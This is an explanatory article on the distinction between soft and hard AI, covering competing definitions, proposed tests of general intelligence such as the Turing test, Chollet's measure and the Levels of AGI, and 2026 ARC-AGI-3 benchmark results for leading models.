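# Hard and soft artificial intelligence: what the distinction means, where today's systems fall, and why forecasts of hard AI run from a few years to never

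## What do "soft AI" and "hard AI" mean?

Soft AI and hard AI are informal names for two kinds of artificial intelligence. Soft AI, which many writers call weak or narrow AI, produces intelligent-looking results in limited tasks by any method that works. A chess program is the standard example. Hard AI would match people's ability to reason and adapt across unfamiliar situations. Some researchers hold that the best current systems already qualify as hard AI, others expect it within a few years or decades, and a few think that nobody will ever build it.

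This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the terms mean. People have used "soft" and "hard" to mean several different things, and a system can be soft in one sense and hard in another.

### How writers have used the words

Neither term has an official definition. Author and radio host Kurt Andersen opened a 2014 Vanity Fair article by saying that artificial intelligence was suddenly everywhere, though it was still "what the experts call soft A.I." Irving Wladawsky-Berger quoted the line on his technology blog in January 2015 and explained how he understood it. He used "soft", "weak" and "narrow" AI interchangeably for statistical methods that process vast amounts of data on powerful computers and produce results that people associate with intelligence. The builders of such systems draw inspiration from the brain but do not try to mimic it. His examples were two IBM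 machines, Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Watson, which beat the two best players of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. He called the opposite of soft AI "strong" instead of "hard", and used the term for AI that would match or exceed people in just about any cognitive task.

In 2016 a reader asked George Neville-Neil, a programmer with an advice column in the magazine ACM Queue under the name Kode Vicious, about a company that offered to analyse sales data with "Soft AI". The reader could find only a slick interface on top of standard analytical models, and suspected that the company had picked the word "soft" in order to trademark it. *The Chess Player who Couldn't Pass the Salt*, his reply, called "soft" and "weak" marketing buzzwords for what was really statistics on large data sets. It also argued that someone who could beat a grandmaster but could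 not pass the salt when asked would hardly strike us as intelligent, because chess tests skill at chess.

A lecturer at Middlesex University in London draws the distinction differently. In *Soft AI vs. Hard AI*, an undated teaching slide, hard AI "solves the problem the way people do", while soft AI solves it in any way it can. Google's search engine is soft by this standard. The slide's example of hard AI is ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, meaning a program with fixed mechanisms for memory and reasoning in which psychologists build simulations of people working on a task. The lecturer prefers hard AI because soft solutions are brittle and do not extend to new problems. For instance, programmers typically give a robot a vision system that exchanges no information with the system that moves it. In *Hard AI vs. Soft AI*, a page from the same site, the lecturer recommends following the human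 model as the best route to "real AI" but concedes that we don't know how people solve problems.

The most recent of these uses comes from the technology blogger Daniel Miessler (2026), in *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Miessler's "soft AGI" is a product that emulates general learning well enough to replace office workers, and his "hard AGI" is a technology that really learns as generally as people do. He expected one or more soft AGI products in 2026 or 2027, which would go through new-employee orientation, take instructions from a manager and deliver finished work. Andersen's soft AI included much simpler systems, such as the automated telephone voice that refills a prescription.

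### Range and method

These writers use the distinction in two senses. The range sense concerns how many kinds of task a system can handle, and the method sense concerns whether it solves them the way people do. Neville-Neil's complaint about the salt is about range. The Middlesex definition is purely about method, though the lecturer bets that copying the human method will also produce human range. Wladawsky-Berger mixes the two senses by defining soft AI as both narrow and not aimed at mimicking the brain. Miessler's soft AGI is broad, but it counts as soft because of a doubt about how it gets its results.

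The academic debate over AGI has the same split. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes two competing views, one defining intelligence by internal process and the other by external performance, and argues against the second.

Since the questions are independent, they give four combinations.

| | Solves tasks unlike people | Solves tasks the way people do |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range** | A chess program such as Deep Blue | An ACT-R model of a person doing arithmetic |
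| **Broad range** | A large language model (column in dispute) | A person |

Deep Blue belongs in the top left because it chose its moves in a way no human player does. It could evaluate 100 to 200 million positions a second, using rules of thumb to steer the search towards promising lines, according to the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt (2022) in *From So Simple a Beginning*. An ACT-R model of arithmetic would be just as narrow, and worse at sums than a pocket calculator, but it is meant to recall sums from memory as people do and make mistakes on the same sums.

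The large language model is difficult to place. It is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text, and the same model can draft a contract, translate it and write a program to check the dates. That breadth puts it in the bottom row, at least compared with Deep Blue, but its column is harder to determine. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of California San Diego quoted in an article by Erika Johnson for the university, says that these models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning", and that nobody has a detailed account of how their abilities emerged. The models could still apply their skills much as people do, just as someone who learned French from a grammar book may parse a sentence in much the same way as someone who grew up in Lyon.

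How many kinds of task a model can handle is a separate question from whether it handles them as a person would. Success at a hundred kinds of task does not show that the model does any of them the way a person does, and a model that multiplies in an unusual way is not necessarily narrow. In many arguments about whether a machine is "really" intelligent, one side cites the range of tasks it can do and the other cites how it does them.

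Range also comes in degrees, which a table with two rows hides. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that grades systems on both performance and generality. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "Competent" general system would perform at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one would outperform everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it has enormous skill but a tiny range. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the scheme grades what a system can do and ignores the process, so it is purely a range-sense definition. The paper also notes that the scheme still treats generality as either "narrow" or "general",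 which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised. They proposed five levels of generality instead, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

### Searle's weak and strong AI

Philosophers use a separate pair of terms, "weak" and "strong" AI, to ask whether a machine has a mind. The American philosopher John Searle introduced them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more exactly. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and that the program explains how people do so too. Searle did not object to the weak claim, but he attacked the strong one with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols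 he cannot read.

Strong AI in this sense need not be broad. Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't say, and Schank's program could draw similar inferences about restaurants. The program was very narrow, which made it soft AI in the range sense, but partisans of strong AI claimed that it understood the stories, so they considered it strong AI in Searle's sense. Conversely, if Searle is right about programs, a machine might do every job in the economy without understanding anything.

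Searle claimed that no set of purely formal principles is enough for understanding, since a person could follow them all and understand nothing. He wrote that his argument did not rest on the fact that different machines can reach the same output by different formal principles, so he was not asking the method question either. By this argument, a program could reproduce the steps of human thought exactly, and so count as hard AI for the Middlesex lecturer, without having a mind. Wladawsky-Berger uses Searle's term "strong AI" differently, to mean a machine with human range.

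### Artificial general intelligence

Most current writing on hard AI, meaning AI with a broad range of abilities, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025), the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997. It became popular in the 2000s as a name for a system that could understand, learn and act across many domains as flexibly as a human mind.

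Definitions of AGI require a system to be broad, but differ on how capable it must be and compared with whom. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects other definitions, including one from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who in 2023 required a system to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. The same paper includes the psychologist Gary Marcus's definition, which requires flexible and general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to that of humans. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet the first definition and fail all the others, so two people who give different dates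 for AGI may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing about the technology.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) measures both performance and generality against human abilities, and says it remains unclear how far current systems are from matching them. The answer has financial consequences. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI announces that it has reached AGI, and the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify the announcement. Béchard reasonably asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

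### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. To make a large language model, developers train such a network to predict what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the connection strengths slightly to reduce any error in the predictions. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts. By the end, the network has learned a great deal about language and the things people use it to describe.

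The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that are correct. Newer models learn in this way to write out intermediate steps before answering. The industry calls them reasoning systems, though whether they actually reason is disputed.

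IBM built Deep Blue specifically to play chess, whereas no one writes rules for chess, tax law or Portuguese at any stage of building a language model. The model can handle many subjects because its training text covers many subjects, which is why the old assumption that working AI is narrow AI became harder to defend.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The software around the model, called its harness, feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. For example, if the model outputs a command to run code, the harness runs the code and returns the result as new input. This cycle repeats until the task is over. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and engineers can sometimes raise it by changing the harness alone.

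Scores mostly come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to test and compare systems, such as answering exam questions or fixing faults in real software. Using the same tasks makes the comparison fair, but a model may do well because its training data included the questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names this contamination as one reason for what it calls the evaluation gap, the tendency of systems to do better in tests than in real use.

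### The AI effect

Once a machine performs a task well, people stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. Chess was once a proxy for thinking, but Béchard observes that it suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won. Kevin Kelly, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, wrote in Wired that people used to say only a superintelligent AI could drive a car or win at Jeopardy! or chess, then called each achievement mechanical once AI managed it. The Turing test is a more recent case. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and has to say which is which. Johnson reports that in March 2025 researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The machine's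 success received little news coverage.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose view Béchard summarises, thinks that people redefine real intelligence to keep humans special. If the distinction rests only on this habit, calling every working system soft is empty, because hard AI would mean whatever machines cannot do yet and no machine could ever count as hard AI.

Sometimes, though, a task is demoted because people have learned something about what it requires. Before anyone had built a strong chess program, it was reasonable to suppose that grandmaster play required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that fast search was enough. Shadbolt notes that what had gone into Deep Blue proved hard to transfer to any other task. IBM learned something similar after Watson's quiz victory, when it tried to turn the system into a physician and ended up with assistants for routine work.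 People who concluded that chess and quizzes had been poor tests of general ability therefore had reasons beyond pride. A fair way to tell the two cases apart is by date. A requirement written down before any machine had met it deserves more weight than one that appears just after a machine succeeds.

### The claim that every working system is soft

Shadbolt's essay from spring 2022 states the older consensus well. He wrote that AI systems "remain singular task-achieving architectures" and that AGI was unlikely to arrive any time soon, though he saw no reason to rule it out in principle. Most of his examples support the first claim. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go, AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, and each excelled within its own domain. The exception was GPT-3, a language model that he said could "be adapted to work on a wide range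 of tasks". He treated it as a basis for on-demand services, which was a sensible reading at the time, before ChatGPT came out that November.

By February 2026, Bergen and three colleagues at UC San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and David Danks, had argued the opposite in Nature, claiming that current language models already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account, they reason that general intelligence cannot require the ability to do every cognitive task, because no individual person can. They say it requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. They sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the leading models have met the first two.

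This argument uses the range sense, as its proponents make explicit when they deny that intelligence has to follow the human model. Someone could accept all of it and still call the same systems soft in the method sense, or reject it on range alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, calls these systems "general-purpose" because they perform many kinds of task, and "jagged" because they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some basic ones. Such a system is plainly not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but it may still fall short of what a person can do in a situation nobody prepared it for. The sections on current systems test the older claim against the evidence on unfamiliar problems, reasoning and open-ended work.

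## How could anyone tell hard AI from soft AI?

A test for hard AI is only useful if soft AI fails it. Researchers have proposed many tests, but none is generally accepted, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper assesses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against a long list of them. The tests differ mainly in whether they measure how human a system seems, how many things it can do, or how little practice it needs to learn something new.

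### The imitation game

In Turing's game, the hidden person and the hidden machine each claim to be the person, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing intended the test to be very broad, since the interrogator can ask about almost any field of human activity. He also argued that if nobody could tell the two apart, nobody would have grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

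The UC San Diego experiment with GPT-4.5, reported in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), used this three-way design. (This is the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who argues that AGI has arrived.) The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, who each played eight five-minute rounds, sometimes as interrogator and sometimes as witness. This gave 1,023 usable games. The researchers also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

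| System | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Most of the difference came from the persona, a set of instructions to act like a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The model was also told not to pretend to know a lot about the world. GPT-4.5 therefore did better partly because it seemed to know less. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right.

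Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. They deny that the models won by simple tricks alone, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person to win. That defence is reasonable, but five minutes of small talk still doesn't test general ability. Even ELIZA beat a real person in nearly a quarter of its games, in some cases because the interrogator thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Longer games or expert interrogators might make it harder for a machine to win.

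GPT-4 had come close in earlier experiments. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported that its best prompt succeeded in 49.7% of games. A year later, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54%. However, interrogators in the 2024 experiment spoke to one witness at a time, and they judged real people to be human 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore still did worse than people, whereas GPT-4.5 beat them head to head.

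### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, removed the human from the definition. They define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that takes turns with the agent: it sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and so on. Chess is one environment, and so is guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The agent's score is

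$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable ones. These are the environments whose behaviour a computer program could specify, including any element of chance. Their total reward can never exceed 1.
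- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

The term 2 to the power of −K(μ) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The weights have to differ, since nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because it expresses Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number in the series 2,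 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58 for k = 5.

Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. It earns a very high reward in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations would outscore it. The formula therefore excludes soft AI in the range sense, but it allows soft AI in the method sense because it places no limits on how the agent works inside. People would not necessarily score highest, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a person would do in complex environments.

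Nobody can compute the sum, because it has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run for ever and no general method can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish. In practice, testers could generate programs at random, let the agent interact with each one and weight its results by program length, but a soft system might then pass by learning the peculiarities of the sample.

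The choice of weights is also disputable. Program length depends on the programming language, so switching languages can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

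### What a skill costs to learn

Neither Turing nor Legg and Hutter penalise a system for the knowledge it starts with. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks this is a serious mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. For example, a program could store the right action for a huge number of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, copy the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, it could play any video game well despite having almost no ability to generalise.

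Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the averaging over possible courses of training, each task adds the following to a system's score:

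$$\text{value of the task} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, relative to the length of the solution. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the final solution that the system could not get from its starting state together with the simplest strategy that works in training. The final score is an average over all the tasks in a chosen range.

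Suppose two systems both reach 90% on a new game, one after a million practice games and the other after twenty. Their skill is equal, but their scores on Chollet's measure of intelligence can differ tenfold. As an invented example, say the game has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and each system starts with priors of 0.2. If the fast learner's twenty games amount to an experience of 0.3, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.9. If the slow learner's million games amount to 4.8, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 4.8), or 0.09.

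The slow learner played 50,000 times as many games, but the gap is much smaller than that because Chollet measures experience by useful information rather than by the number of games. He counts steps only until a system has absorbed what it needs, so a system that takes ten steps is charged with ten, even if repetitive steps follow, and one that takes a hundred to absorb the same material is charged with a hundred. A more realistic calculation might widen the gap, since a million games cover so many positions that little in the test would be new, which lowers the generalisation difficulty. A third system, whose programmers had written in the winning strategy, would need no practice but would score close to zero because it would have nothing left to work out.

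These quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed. His practical substitute is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that developers do not see in advance. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its third version, ARC-AGI-3, using the standard harness. Chollet thinks a fair test should require only knowledge that people are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added. He would not give such a test to a system with more built-in knowledge than that.

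Language models are difficult to assess on these terms because their pre-training could count as either practice or prior knowledge. Counting it as practice means they have had far more than any person, while counting it as prior knowledge requires working out how much of the text is relevant to a given puzzle.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about range. He considers human intelligence broad but specialised. His example is that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest. He argues that a measure of general AI should therefore use the range of tasks that matter to people, because that is the only range anyone can meaningfully assess. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue with nearly the same title as his paper, supports the view that efficient learning is a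 sign of intelligence but casts doubt on whether it is the whole of it. Chollet himself says that his definition is not the one true definition.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates AI systems on six levels of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes its definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, so a system cannot earn a high general rating from its best subjects alone. A model that beat 99% of skilled adults on 40% of tasks but fell below the median on the rest would not count as "Competent" AGI, which requires median performance across most tasks. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the systems of around 2024 were only "Emerging AGI" by this standard, one level above no AI.

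The general category's tasks include learning new skills, which brings the scheme a little closer to Chollet's approach. A system that is soft in the method sense could still reach the top level. The scheme leaves testers to choose the tasks and find people for comparison. A system could look more general than it is if they chose tasks close to its training data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which builds on the scheme, says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

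### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues took their tasks from human intelligence testing. They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistics on which test results correlate. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, which it then divides into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%, so a system with the full skills of a well-educated adult would score 100%.

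| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

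The test of on-the-spot reasoning includes a card-sorting task in which the system has to infer an unstated rule from being told whether each answer was right. Long-term storage covers things like remembering the name of someone you met yesterday. Both models scored zero on storage, because they did not keep new information from one conversation to the next.

The definition's official website gives scores for only these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a 2026 paper on how people and AI affect each other's abilities, still uses the 2025 figures. The 57% is therefore a historical score and should not be applied to the much newer systems of late 2026.

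Testing the abilities separately is meant to catch what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", where a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A developer can make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by feeding it the whole history of a project each time it runs, or for its unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that feeding in the history is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Whether to forbid such aids is partly a matter of judgement, since people use notebooks too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists how to treat memory among the choices the definition leaves open, along with how to weight the abilities and how to adapt human tests to machines.

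The total can mislead as well. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with no long-term storage could score 90% and still be badly impaired by amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. The total also depends heavily on the method of averaging. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each has at least one zero in the table. The definition also leaves out physical skills and senses such as touch and smell, so a machine with a perfect score might still be unable to cook dinner.

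### Ten tasks and a bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, who also worked on the Hendrycks definition, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain, they agreed that success at eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks are to:

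1. watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately
2. read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request
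7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

An ordinary adult might do four of these tasks, two require an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people achieve. A system that completes eight must therefore complete at least two of the hardest four. Almost everyone alive would fail, so a system's failure does not show that it is less general than a person. Success would be more informative, particularly because the tasks were on record before anyone claimed the bet.

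The rules are meant to stop soft AI from winning with ten specialised programs, so ten completely separate systems would not count. Some tailoring is allowed, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The judges need discretion because terms such as "Pulitzer-calibre" have no exact meaning, and the rules give them broad discretion, including over how general a winning system is. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. When Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus cited the ten tasks in reply, AGI Society reports.

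### What each test measures

None of these tests can establish that a machine solves problems the way people do. For that, researchers would have to compare the machine's workings, or at least its pattern of mistakes, with a person's. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) attempts something similar with the Minimal Cognitive Grid, a scheme for ranking computer models by how plausible they are as accounts of human thought. The scheme also scores generality, and half of that score comes from sensing and movement, so a program without a body could get at most half marks for it, however well it reasoned.

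| Test | Range | Method | Efficiency of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Partly: any topic, but only in conversation | No | No |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Yes: every computable environment | No | Partly: slow learners can miss early rewards, but built-in knowledge is free |
| Chollet's measure | Yes, within a chosen range of tasks | Indirectly: built-in knowledge and practice lower the score | Yes |
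| Levels of AGI | Yes | No | Slightly: learning new skills is one of the tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Yes: ten mental abilities | Partly: separate tests can expose workarounds | Partly: mainly through memory storage |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Yes: ten demanding tasks | No | Partly: one task is to learn a new game quickly |
| Minimal Cognitive Grid | Partly | Yes | No |

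## Can today's systems handle problems unlike those they were trained on?

A system that is soft in the range sense should fail when a task is far from anything in its training. Two kinds of evidence on this come from 2026, when puzzle designers gave AI models games that nobody outside the project had played, and mathematicians used the models on unsolved problems.

### Games without instructions

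Chollet's original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, consist of pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. Language models also did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. By November 2026 the leading models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and up to 95.8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

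ARC Prize doubts that scores on the first two versions of its benchmark still measure how well systems handle new problems. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used the same numbers for colours as ARC puzzles do (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. That strongly suggests that the training data included a lot of ARC material. A developer could also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. Nvidia's team won the 2025 competition with a small model and synthetic puzzles. After enough training of this kind, a hidden puzzle is only a new example of a familiar type.

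ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In an invented example, one key slides a red block to the left, the block stops at a grey line, and touching a yellow square opens a gap in the line. The player has to notice all this, guess that the gap is worth reaching, and try it. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. One real game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

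The designers made games that require no prior knowledge beyond what Chollet thinks people are born with. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of everyday objects, and they don't use learned conventions such as green meaning "go". If one short program could solve two games, the designers considered them too similar. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The designers made the other 110 harder and different in kind so that practice on the public ones would help less.

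The score depends on how many actions the model takes as well as whether it finishes. If a strong human player finishes a level in 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finished the first level in as many actions as the human, but finished no other levels, would score 6.7%.

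ARC Prize is right that humans can solve 100% of the games, but only in the sense that some people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

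### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's official setup |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | ARC Prize's official setup |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | ARC Prize's official setup |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
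| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The best score in March was less than a tenth of what a model would score by finishing just the easy first level of every game at human speed. The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. At that point, the games were good evidence that every working system is soft. But in July, Anthropic's new model scored 30.16% and finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

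GPT-6 Astra's best run in September came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that in one of its adapter runs, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could finish the games would need to explore far more than a person, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

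Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In one game, it wrote down, in its own shorthand, the length of each moving part and the order in which to extend and retract them. In a separate trial, with a more elaborate harness that let it run code, Astra built software for the maze game. It started with a program for finding routes, added one for the guards and then another for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the board. ARC Prize warns against comparing that trial with human play because the human testers had no such tools.

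ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, has five more models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 96% by mid-November. The list does not include the harness used for each score. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%, far above Astra's score on the Standard harness, so the later figures are probably adapter scores too.

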